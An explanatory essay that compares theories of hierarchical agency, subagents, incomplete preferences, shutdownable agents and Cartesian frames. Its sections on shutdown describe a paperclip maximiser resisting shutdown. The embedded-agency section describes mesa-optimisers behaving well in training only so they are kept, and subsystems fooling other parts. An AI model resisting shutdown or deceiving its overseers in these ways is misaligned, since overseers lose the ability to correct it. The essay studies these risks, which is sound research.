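# Hierarchical agency compared with work on subagents, boundaries, embedded agency and cooperative AI

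## Kulveit's question about agents made of agents

In hierarchical agency, a system and its parts both behave like agents. For example, a company pursues market share while its employees pursue their own careers, and a state has a foreign policy that many of its citizens may dislike. Jan Kulveit, a former physicist at Charles University in Prague, uses the term in his work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. He argues that alignment researchers keep encountering agents made of other agents, and that they lack a mathematical theory of how the two levels relate.

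Several other lines of work deal with the same systems. John Wentworth studies minds and markets as collections of subagents. Scott Garrabrant works on agents that are part of the world they reason about. Andrew Critch works on the boundaries between living systems and their surroundings, and on what happens when many people delegate to many AI systems at once. Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. Kulveit listed what he would require of a theory, and the other work can be assessed against his list.

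### When a group counts as an agent

Kulveit uses "agent" in a modest sense taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three stances an observer can adopt toward any system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system from the laws of physics, and in the design stance, from what it is built to do. In the intentional stance, the observer ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and expects it to act sensibly on them. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit described an agent as a system whose description in the intentional stance is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" lets an observer predict a good deal from six words, while a physical description of the same cat would be enormous.

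The test works on groups too. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit discussed the cases in writing with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which supplied many of the examples for him to accept or correct. An observer can often predict a firm from its strategy and its beliefs about the market, and can predict its employees in the same way. The firm is then a superagent, an agent composed of other agents, and the employees are its subagents. A random crowd fails the test because its members don't coordinate, and an observer can predict it better from the individual people and the physics of crowds.

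Hierarchical agency needs at least two levels where the intentional stance is useful, and an ant colony may have only one. The stance is clearly useful for the colony, which *A Phylogeny of Agents* counts as goal-directed because it adapts when someone moves the food and finds another path when someone blocks one. Each ant follows pheromone trails, drops chemicals when it carries food and avoids obstacles. It is less clear whether the stance is useful for a single ant, since a handful of rules already predicts its behavior well.

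The "super" in "superagent" does not imply greater strength. Kulveit's example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has some agency, though far less than any of its members. He admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together", and uses the stance test as a working substitute. *The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency*, an essay on organisations, lists Markov blankets (statistical boundaries that screen a system's inside from its outside), causal emergence and integrated information as other possible criteria, then puts the problem aside and assumes that the basic agents are given.

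### Vertical relations and the cult

Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two firms in a price war or two states in an arms race. Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, called these relations horizontal when it announced its programme in 2022. It called relations between a composite agent and its parts vertical, and said that nothing comparably good existed for describing them.

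Some existing mathematics covers part of the vertical direction. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, works upward, using a rule to turn individuals' preferences into a collective choice. It treats the individuals as fundamental and doesn't represent what the collective might want from them. In models of a market and its traders, influence runs both ways, but the group thinks these models allow too narrow a range of interactions. It wants something "more like a vertical game theory".

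The group's best example is a movement that turns its followers into cultists. The superagent modifies and exploits its members, who become less like agents while the whole becomes more like one. This is easy to follow in ordinary language but hard to formalize, as Kulveit explained to Filan. The cultists would say they approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that economists use to represent preferences, agree with what the cult wants. A healthy family might show the same agreement, so a measure of how well the preferences of whole and part match cannot separate the two cases. The difference has to lie in something else, such as how much agency each level has and who took it from whom. Kulveit thinks members of a good family gain power by belonging to it, but he concedes that how to measure that gain formally is an open question.

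A superagent can also lose agency to its parts, until it weakens or falls apart. Kulveit accepts cancer as a failure of this kind, in which one part breaks the contract with the rest. Two superagents can also compete for the people they share. For example, a team inside a company may compete with the company for employees' loyalty.

### Three requirements

From cases like these Kulveit drew three requirements for a theory.

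1. Objects at every level must be of the same type. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is a different kind of object from a voter. If one kind of object represents both a company and its staff, it passes, and the same step can then be repeated upward or downward without end.
2. The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense.
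3. The objects must represent intentionality, meaning beliefs and goals. These should include goals about other levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

The first requirement is stricter than the word "hierarchical" suggests. Kulveit also calls the theory he wants "scale-free", and a theory with three layers that do three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. One commenter on the dialogue doubted that a scale-free theory exists, because in physics the symmetries that hold at a small scale can break completely at a larger one, and the same may be true of agents. Only producing a working theory can answer this doubt. Another commenter suggested that people are more agent-like than mobs or countries, so a common type would have to allow for degrees of agency. That seems easy to accommodate, since Dennett's test is already a matter of degree.

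Existing formalisms tend to meet only some of the requirements. Game theory includes preferences and strategies, but usually treats players and coalitions as different things. Kulveit thinks Garrabrant's Cartesian frames come closer, but their objects have no goals.

### Why active inference looks promising

The framework Kulveit likes best comes from neuroscience. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and the signals sent inward mainly carry the error, which is the difference between the prediction and the input. In an older picture of perception, the brain processes signals from the eye step by step into something abstract. Active inference, which Karl Friston began, extends predictive processing to action. Suppose I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea, but my hand is empty. I can remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking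 up the cup. Active inference describes both with the same equations.

Filan asked how one mechanism can handle both beliefs and desires, since a belief that doesn't fit the world should change, while a desire that doesn't fit should lead us to change the world. Kulveit replied that the brain can treat the cup as given and infer the most likely position of its muscles, which leads to the movement. This explains the movement better than the desire. Kulveit himself said that, by default, a system that only reduces prediction error would just make its surroundings more predictable. The standard solution is a "fixed prior", a belief that evidence cannot revise. If evolution has fixed the expectation of a normal body temperature, a cold animal cannot remove the error by changing that expectation, so it has to warm up. People also learn expectations during their lives, such as wearing a sweater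 outdoors at ten degrees, and these work like goals.

Active inference is attractive for hierarchical agency because it makes beliefs and goals one type of thing, roughly "beliefs", and because predictions and control signals flow both up and down in the versions closest to neuroscience. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) applied the idea to a group. It describes a collective and its members in a single framework, and treats the collective's self-organisation as inference that reduces free energy, a measure of the mismatch between model and input. In its simulations, free energy fell as the individual agents became more sophisticated, most clearly between a baseline version and one whose agents could model each other's minds and align their goals. But the collective in this model infers from sensory states only and has no active states, so it perceives without acting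 and is not yet the same kind of thing as its members.

Kulveit is cautious about the framework. He thinks predictive processing is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists but its extension to action is disputed, and he suspects that trying to explain all living things this way may go too far. He compares the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when nobody was sure which formulations were equivalent.

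### Why it would matter for alignment

Training may leave an AI with several objectives, one part tracking helpfulness and another harmlessness, and nobody has specified how to resolve conflicts between them or how they should change over time. Kulveit's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Without disputing that this was a failure, he points out that the behaviour also served somebody's wishes, since the journalist got a famous story and Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot. He argues that an AI with conflicting instructions and no rule for resolving them will still end up aligned with something. The people an AI serves also have conflicting wants. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group models a person as several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world and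 some mechanism, such as voting, that combines those wants. "Aligned with this person" then has several incompatible meanings, and under some of them a successfully aligned AI would have reason to push the person toward greater consistency, which the group considers potentially dangerous. Kulveit hopes that a good theory could identify fair ways of resolving inner conflict, and even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

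### A toy test of collective intent

A reviewer of the dialogue, who was not entirely sold on the hierarchical frame, nonetheless turned part of the question into mathematics. Let $D$ be the decisions open to an agent, $W$ the possible states of the world, $O$ the outcomes, and $G$ a known process that turns a decision and a world into a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose the agent chooses $d^*$. An observer can ascribe intent to that choice if there is some belief $\zeta$ and some utility function $u$ for which $d^*$ is the unique maximum, over all decisions $d$, of

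$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\zeta(d),\; o\sim G(d,w)}\,[u(o)].$$

The belief $\zeta(d)$ may vary with $d$, so the agent can think the world depends on what it decides. For a group, the observer treats the members' joint choices as one decision, counts the choices of everyone outside the group as part of the world, and applies the same test. If the test succeeds, the group has collective intent.

Suppose two players can each play heads, play tails or flip a fair coin, with nothing else in the world to be uncertain about, and both flip. The first player has intent if she wants the two results to match and believes that the other player will foresee her choice, answering heads with tails and tails with heads. Flipping is then her unique best choice, because it produces a match half the time, while playing heads or tails never does. The second player likewise has intent if he wants a mismatch and expects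 his opponent to copy any definite choice he makes. Both results depend on the players' beliefs. A player who thought the other's move was independent of her own would value flipping at exactly the average of heads and tails, so flipping could not be better than both.

When the pair is treated as one agent, both players' moves are part of its decision, so no belief is left to adjust. Two coin flips make all four outcomes equally likely, so under any utility function the observer tries, flipping is worth the average of the four outcomes' utilities. The best outcome is worth at least that much, and the pair could get it for certain by playing it outright. Flipping is therefore never the unique best joint choice, so the pair has no intent even though each player does. If both had played heads, the pair would pass, with a utility function that values two heads above every other outcome.

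The test meets the same-type requirement, since it applies the same mathematics to individuals and groups, and it represents beliefs and goals. It is also very permissive, because it attributes collective intent to two strangers who happen to play heads. Nobody would learn much by calling them an agent, so the test captures less than Dennett's criterion of usefulness. It also cannot express a cult's wish to change its members, because utility is defined over outcomes, which do not include the members' own goals. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

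### Whether a mind has agents in it

The alignment argument depends on the case of a single mind, which is harder than that of firms or states, and a commenter on the dialogue questioned Kulveit about it. The commenter asked whether the real question was still the alignment of whatever sits at the top of the hierarchy, and whether mathematics was the right tool, given that economists and psychologists rarely rely on one formalism for a whole system. Kulveit answered that the top level need not be the powerful one, and that he expects the first artificial general intelligence to be a composite in the sense that a human mind is one. He also argued that a formal specification of how values should evolve would hold up better as AI systems grow more intelligent. He compared training a model to minimise a defined distance between two probability distributions with telling it in English to be less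 surprised. A model under strong optimisation may drift far from what people mean by "surprised".

The commenter then objected that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind. The idea has been around since Marvin Minsky, is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and in the commenter's view isn't very useful. The commenter also said that the parts of future AI systems will differ in capabilities and tendencies without being much like agents. The exchange ended there, and Kulveit's earlier replies state his expectation about minds more than they defend it.

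One commenter on the 2022 announcement noted that a three-layer neural network can be described as one agent or as three agents passing messages, and its training runs identically either way. Being able to divide a system into agents therefore doesn't show that it is made of them. But suppose each layer specialised in one task, and training adjusted it only for success at that task. The layers would then acquire different values, and the network's behaviour would be a compromise among them. Real networks are not nearly so neatly divided, as the commenter said. Still, the example shows that Kulveit's view would be supported if the parts' separate goals predicted the behaviour of the whole better than a single set of goals could. His own evidence is mostly introspective. He observes that some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries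 for an arrangement in which his desires "trust the whole".

### What exists so far

Kulveit has presented a research aim but has not published a finished formalism for it. In May 2026 he still listed "actually good mathematized theories of cooperation and coordination" among his interests on his profile, where he also recommended Richard Ngo's work on a scale-free theory of agency alongside his own dialogue. His later writing on related subjects is conceptual or experimental. *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* (2025) uses Dennett's stances to sort out informal ideas about how groups of ideas spread, and *The Artificial Self* (2026), written with co-authors, argues that human concepts such as self and agent often fit AI systems badly.

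The nearest thing to a formal answer came from elsewhere, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The paper represents agents as probability distributions and combines them by log-pooling, which multiplies the weighted distributions together and rescales the result. The combined agent is therefore also a probability distribution, the same kind of object as its parts. The paper gives conditions under which an agent can be split into any chosen number of distinct subagents, such as drives to eat, sleep and play, that pool back into the original and all favour the combination. It remains an open problem how to find suitable subagents when they aren't known in advance. Unanimous support is also a poor criterion for the cult, because the members' approval is part of the problem.

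The field has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers, according to *Aligning what?*, a Shallow Review survey entry that groups Kulveit with Ngo and several organisations.

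## Wentworth's subagents: committees, markets and contracts

John Wentworth began by asking what a financial market's utility function is. Financial markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can easily exploit, and a family of results called coherence arguments seems to imply that such a system maximises a utility function. Wentworth first concluded that a market has no utility function, because it works like a committee, and a committee can be unexploitable without maximising anything. Four years later he decided that this conclusion was wrong.

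### Coherence arguments and incomplete preferences

According to a coherence argument, a system either acts as if it were maximising some utility function or throws away resources. In the simplest version, which philosophers call a money pump, the system's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a diner prefers mushroom pizza to cheese, pepperoni to mushroom, and cheese to pepperoni. The diner will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original pizza and less money.

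Avoiding cycles isn't enough to give the diner a utility function, though. A utility function ranks every pair of options or makes them equal, while incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked. A diner with such preferences might keep whichever of pepperoni or mushroom they already hold and refuse to trade it for the other, so no trader can pump money out of them. This differs from indifference. A diner who valued the two pizzas equally would switch if offered a penny, but a diner with a gap in their preferences may turn the penny down.

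### A committee where everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth pointed out that groups can have these preferences. For example, a committee of two might change its pizza only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. It will never trade one topping for the other, because the member who would lose their preferred topping would veto it.

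Conversely, if preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes will reproduce them. Each option becomes a point in a space with one dimension per member, where each coordinate is that member's utility. Cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and the pizza with both toppings at (1, 1). The committee accepts a move if it lowers no coordinate and raises at least one. The smallest number of dimensions that can represent the preferences this way is called their order dimension. It equals the size of the smallest possible committee, which is two here. Complete preferences need only one dimension, so an ordinary utility maximiser is a committee with a single member.

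Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we split "New York" into two states, one for each route. In a market, the hidden part of the state is the distribution of wealth among traders. Two histories can lead to the same prices but make different traders rich, and the market will then hold different portfolios. The traders won't redistribute their wealth on their own, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. Economists say such a market has no representative agent.

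Wentworth suggested that human minds also contain subagents. He bet that an AI given a complete scan of someone's brain wiring would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than a single one. The theorem gives this bet little support, because it guarantees only that some committee would make the same choices, which is no evidence that the committee's members exist in the brain. The theorem also doesn't cover choices under uncertainty, and Wentworth only conjectured that it extends to them.

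### The pizza contract

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, convinced Wentworth that he had overlooked contracts. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as an example of a committee. They start with a cheese pizza and get three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

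John's utility is 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, while David's is 1, 2 and 3 in the same order. John therefore vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they could reach pepperoni more often if each gave up a veto. Their joint preferences also can't come from a utility function that treats unranked options as equal. Mushroom and pepperoni would each have to equal anchovy, and therefore each other, but both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

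Before any offers arrive, John promises not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now rank all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This could still be a bad deal for David if chances to trade away anchovy were much more common than chances to get it. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign to decide which promises will bind, with the odds set to keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The contract then only turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni ones, which is good for both.

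If each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, John's promise should always bind, and David's should bind with probability 7/9.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Final chance with vetoes | Final chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
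| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Each man's expected utility rises by 0.048. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever a system prefers one option to another and ranks neither against some third option. Preferences without that pattern amount to a utility function. A group that keeps signing mutually beneficial contracts should therefore become a single utility maximiser. If a real market has no representative agent, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

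The two presented this as an informal argument and listed its weak points. It assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, although bets or insurance might help if they don't. They also ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. That fits a system whose preferences were fixed in advance by evolution or a designer better than it fits an agent making its own decisions.

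### Planning ahead instead of signing

The argument mattered for AI safety because Elliott Thornley, a philosopher now at MIT, had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI that doesn't resist being shut down. If Wentworth and Lorell were right, such an AI would have a reason to complete its preferences, and doing so would remove the property that made it safe to shut down.

Thornley replied that John and David missed the pepperoni because under the veto rule they considered only the trade on offer. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent with several utility functions considers whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another available one ends in a result that scores at least as high on every utility function and higher on at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. If John and David know that a chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni is coming, they won't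 settle for mushroom, and they don't need a contract. They still don't rank anchovy against pepperoni, so in another situation they might pick either.

Wentworth answered that real agents don't know which trades are coming. When someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza, they can't tell whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Thornley responded by treating the first trade as a lottery. If the later offer has a 50% chance of arriving and they would take it, then accepting anchovy means accepting an even gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. If they also have no preference between this gamble and mushroom, neither choice is a mistake by their own standards.

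Another participant thought keeping the mushroom pizza would still be a mistake. The gamble beats mushroom if the offer arrives, and is merely unranked against it otherwise. Thornley pointed out that this principle leads to cycles. Let A⁺ and A⁻ be slightly better and slightly worse versions of A, and likewise for B, with no version of A ranked against any version of B. The principle then implies

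$$B \succ \tfrac12 B^- + \tfrac12 A^+ \succ A \succ \tfrac12 A^- + \tfrac12 B^+ \succ B.$$

That seems decisive against the principle, since coherence arguments were supposed to rule out cycles. But Thornley conceded a different problem, which is that the Caprice Rule gives an agent no reason to protect its preferential gaps. An agent with a gap between two options may not mind acquiring a preference between them, since the choices it would then make look acceptable to it now.

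Sami Petersen formalized the idea of planning ahead in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent following this rule considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of them. Petersen proved that such an agent never carries out a plan that is strictly worse than another available one. With backward induction, this holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

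He also proved a limit on how far the rule can complete an agent's preferences over time, an effect he called trammelling. If an agent discovers choices it hadn't imagined, but no new outcomes, its choices stay as free as before. New outcomes can remove some of that freedom. But if the outcomes fall into several classes, and the agent can compare outcomes within a class but not across classes, it can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

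Wentworth objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that picking one acceptable plan doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again.

The pizza figures suggest that Wentworth and Petersen disagree less than it seems. The contract gives both men more expected utility than the veto rule does, so an agent that judged plans by both utilities would reject the veto rule at the outset. If plans can include coin flips, any plan that no other plan dominates also maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. A single maximiser could therefore have chosen the same plan, as Wentworth says, though Petersen is right that the agent's preferences needn't determine the weights. For shutdown, as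 Wentworth went on to say, what matters is whether the agent will refuse to spend resources on influencing whether its button is pressed.

Petersen's theorems also concern a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group whose members can make deals. He accepted that collusion looked like the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of subagents. In a real firm or market, members can trade away their vetoes even if the group could avoid waste without such trades.

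### The dispute after POST-agency

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the shutdown proposal further. The agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means it prefers one possible future to another only if it runs for equally long in both. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

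In his example, an agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the other two. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops early, and 3 instead of 2 if it survives, so it allows shutdown. Both actions leave some chance of each length, so the agent can compare them and doesn't choose at random.

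In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the agents learned to be nearly as useful as possible in small grid worlds while choosing almost evenly between lengths. Training can thus produce the behaviour, and Petersen's theorems show that it need not be wasteful. Neither result settles whether a capable agent that could change its own preferences would keep the gaps in them, a difficulty Thornley conceded in 2023.

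### What the committee and the contract leave out

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group considers parts of Wentworth's approach among the closest to its own, though it complains that market models are too narrow. Wentworth's two models are narrow in different ways.

In the 2019 model, the members have complete preferences and the committee doesn't, so the whole is a different type of object from its parts. We could fix this by letting members have incomplete preferences too. But a committee of committees would then be no different from one large committee in which every bottom-level member has a veto, so the middle level would add nothing. The committee also has no goals of its own for its members. It accepts whatever none of them objects to, so it can't exploit them.

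The 2023 contract makes the group a utility maximiser, so the group and its members are again the same type of agent. Kulveit's objection to theories that end in a contract doesn't apply, since signing this one produces an agent. But the model leaves out conflict between the levels. Everyone signs because they expect to gain, and the model assumes that they all keep their word. John may end up with an anchovy pizza he would have vetoed, but he can't back out, so the group has no reason to try to keep him loyal. Neither model can describe a cult that changes what its members want, because the members' utilities are fixed.

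### Ngo's coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, takes seriously the possibility that a member will want to back out. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if utility maximisers merge into a larger one under reasonable-seeming assumptions, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra slice is worth the same to them as the last. If the average gives one of them more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care how it divides the cake, so the smallest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the deal.

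One commenter replied that Alice and Bob, if they really have these preferences, should be happy with equal weights. The merged agent would give the cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and each could expect more cake on average than without the deal. Ngo agreed about the ideal case. He said that in less ideal cases, both would have reason to misreport those costs, and anyone who learned that they would get no more cake would have reason to leave.

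Ngo's alternative, which he called coalitional agency in 2025, is for members to bargain over a decision procedure. They should choose a procedure that each member does best by following honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Ngo also approaches the problem from active inference, which commonly combines conflicting predictions by averaging them, weighted by confidence. Subagents could manipulate that average, so he would have them bet on what will happen in a prediction market, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. He hypothesises that ideal bargainers would often arrive at something like this arrangement. The composite would then have beliefs, given by the market's prices, and goals, given by the votes. Meeting the same-type requirement depends on that hypothesis, because decision procedures don't generally have beliefs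 or goals. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

He prefers "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical" because it already suggests the scale-free structure both men want. Coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions, as Western civilisation divides into countries, which divide into provinces.

### Pooling agents as probabilities

Ngo, Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor worked out a narrower theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which combines agents by log-pooling. If agent $i$ has the distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, the composite is

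$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to one and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. An agent's utility for an outcome is $\log P_i(o)$, so it likes the outcomes it expects. The three chose this utility because neural networks usually train to maximise log-probability. An agent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution.

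With only two possible outcomes, pooling the distributions of two agents that differ never benefits one without harming the other. Each agent wants its own favourite outcome to become more likely, but the pool always lies between the two distributions. The more confident agent therefore loses if both favour the same outcome, and both lose if they favour different ones.

With three or more outcomes, pooling can benefit every member. Suppose one drive gives sleeping 90%, eating 8% and playing 2%, while another gives sleeping 90%, eating 2% and playing 8%. With equal weights, the pool gives sleeping about 91.8% and the others about 4.1% each. Each drive's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360 because the pool makes sleeping, which both favor, more likely. A simple average of the two distributions would leave sleeping at 90% and lower both utilities to about −0.417. The paper proves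 that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

For some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights will make all of them better off. A person can also benefit from joining a group while one of that person's own drives loses, so the theory can represent some conflict between levels. Another theorem concerns the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful makes a hostile persona easier to bring out. If developers increase the weight of a helpful persona enough while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, either similar personas must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. The result applies to components of the mathematical model, which needn't match anything identifiable inside a real network.

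The theory clearly meets Kulveit's same-type requirement, and replacing a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the whole unchanged. It only partly meets the requirement for beliefs and goals, because one distribution has to serve as both and agents have no goals about other levels. It also falls short on expressiveness, as the cult example shows. Once a convert's distribution matches the group's, the convert's expected utility is exactly the same inside and outside the group, however the group brought this about.

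## Where an agent ends: embedded agency, Cartesian frames and boundaries

Wentworth's committees and Ngo's coalitions start from a known list of members. In a real brain or firm, someone first has to work out where one agent stops and the next begins. Standard theories of rational choice skip this step because they place the agent outside the world it acts on.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and acts on only through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller marks where she ends, and she is too small to store a complete model of her world. She can modify herself and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

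AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, describes agents like Alexei well. Demski and Garrabrant divide the unsolved problems for agents like Emmy into four areas. Decision theory is about how she can compare actions when her own choice is just another fact about the world. If she already knows that she will take a ten-dollar bill, the probability that she takes a five instead is zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if she took the five divides zero by zero. Embedded world-models are about reasoning with a model much smaller than the world. Robust delegation is about building a more intelligent successor or helper that still pursues its maker's goals. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it or each other.

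Subsystem alignment is the area closest to Kulveit's question. Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs, and another part acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the other part than to improve the world. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this picture of two separate agents isn't very realistic, but they use it to argue that a design shouldn't depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

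Such conflicts can arise because agents have to split up their work. An agent building a house might delegate the stairs to a subsystem. A subsystem that cares only about stairs may spoil the house, but one that cares about everything the builder cares about is a second house-builder, so delegating to it doesn't simplify the work. The subsystem's goal has to refer back to the main goal without containing all of it, and nobody knows how to arrange this reliably.

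Search makes the problem harder. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs, and the one it finds may itself be an optimiser (a "mesa-optimiser") with a different goal. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but people want many other things. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation might behave well in training only so that the search would keep it.

Testing can't completely rule this out. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0, and the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. In the worst case, then, someone would have to watch the output for an uncomputably long time to be certain it was safe. This particular problem would be easy if people could understand the code.

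Rohin Shah objected in a comment on an earlier version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), that part of the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. A subsystem whose only goal is to design a staircase in one afternoon would have less reason to scheme. Short-term goals help with subsystems that someone designs, but less with those found by a search, because nobody chooses their goals.

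Demski and Garrabrant's aim is also narrower than Kulveit's. They want a unified system whose parts don't work against each other, while Kulveit also wants to describe how the whole treats its parts. A cult would meet the narrower standard because its members no longer resist it.

### Agents as tables of options

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do without a fixed screen and controller. A frame is one of many possible ways to divide the world into an agent and an environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as

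$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W.$$

Here $A$ is the set of choices open to the agent, $E$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from choice $a$ in state $e$. A finite frame is a table with a row for each choice and a column for each state. Two frames are equivalent if they match once we delete duplicate rows and columns.

Garrabrant uses "subagent" more broadly than Kulveit. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), he applies it both to a football player in a team and to an agent that has committed itself to fewer options, which is a subagent of the agent it used to be. He argues that these cases fall under one concept because one simple definition covers both.

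The version that is easiest to interpret is the currying definition, which takes its name from a way of rewriting functions of several inputs. Let $D=(A,E,\cdot)$ be the larger agent's frame. A subagent in Garrabrant's sense plays a game that helps to decide which choice in $A$ the larger agent makes. This game is a second frame, $Z=(B,F,\star)$, where $B$ contains the subagent's options, $F$ contains whatever else affects the decision, and $b\star f$ is a choice in $A$. Putting the two frames together gives a frame with choices $B$ and environments $F\times E$, in which

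$$b\diamond(f,e)=(b\star f)\cdot e.$$

The agent of any frame equivalent to this one is a subagent of $D$'s agent.

Suppose Ann and Ben are a football team. Ann can pass long or short, Ben can run or wait, and the pitch can be dry or wet, so there are eight possible worlds. The team has four joint choices and two environments:

| Team's choice | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Long, run | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
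| Long, wait | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
| Short, run | $w_5$ | $w_6$ |
| Short, wait | $w_7$ | $w_8$ |

Ann has only two choices, and her environment includes Ben as well as the weather:

| Ann's choice | Run, dry | Run, wet | Wait, dry | Wait, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |
| Short | $w_5$ | $w_6$ | $w_7$ | $w_8$ |

The frame $Z$ that connects them is a two-by-two table. Ann picks the row, Ben picks the column, and the entry is the team's joint choice. The team can guarantee that the world will be $w_1$ or $w_2$, while Ann can guarantee only that it will be one of the first four worlds.

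Suppose the team promises that Ben will never wait when Ann passes long. The promise removes the team's second row, and the remaining three-row team is a subagent of the original in Garrabrant's sense. Here $Z$ has only one column, because nobody else helps make the decision.

Frames can also represent what an agent knows. If Ann and Ben see the pitch before choosing, their table grows to sixteen rows, because they can plan one joint choice for a dry pitch and another for a wet one. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant calls a fact observable if the agent can make its choices depend on it in this way. He proves that if the environment has at least one possible state, no agent can both observe a fact and control it. An agent that could do both could make the fact false whenever it observed that the fact was true.

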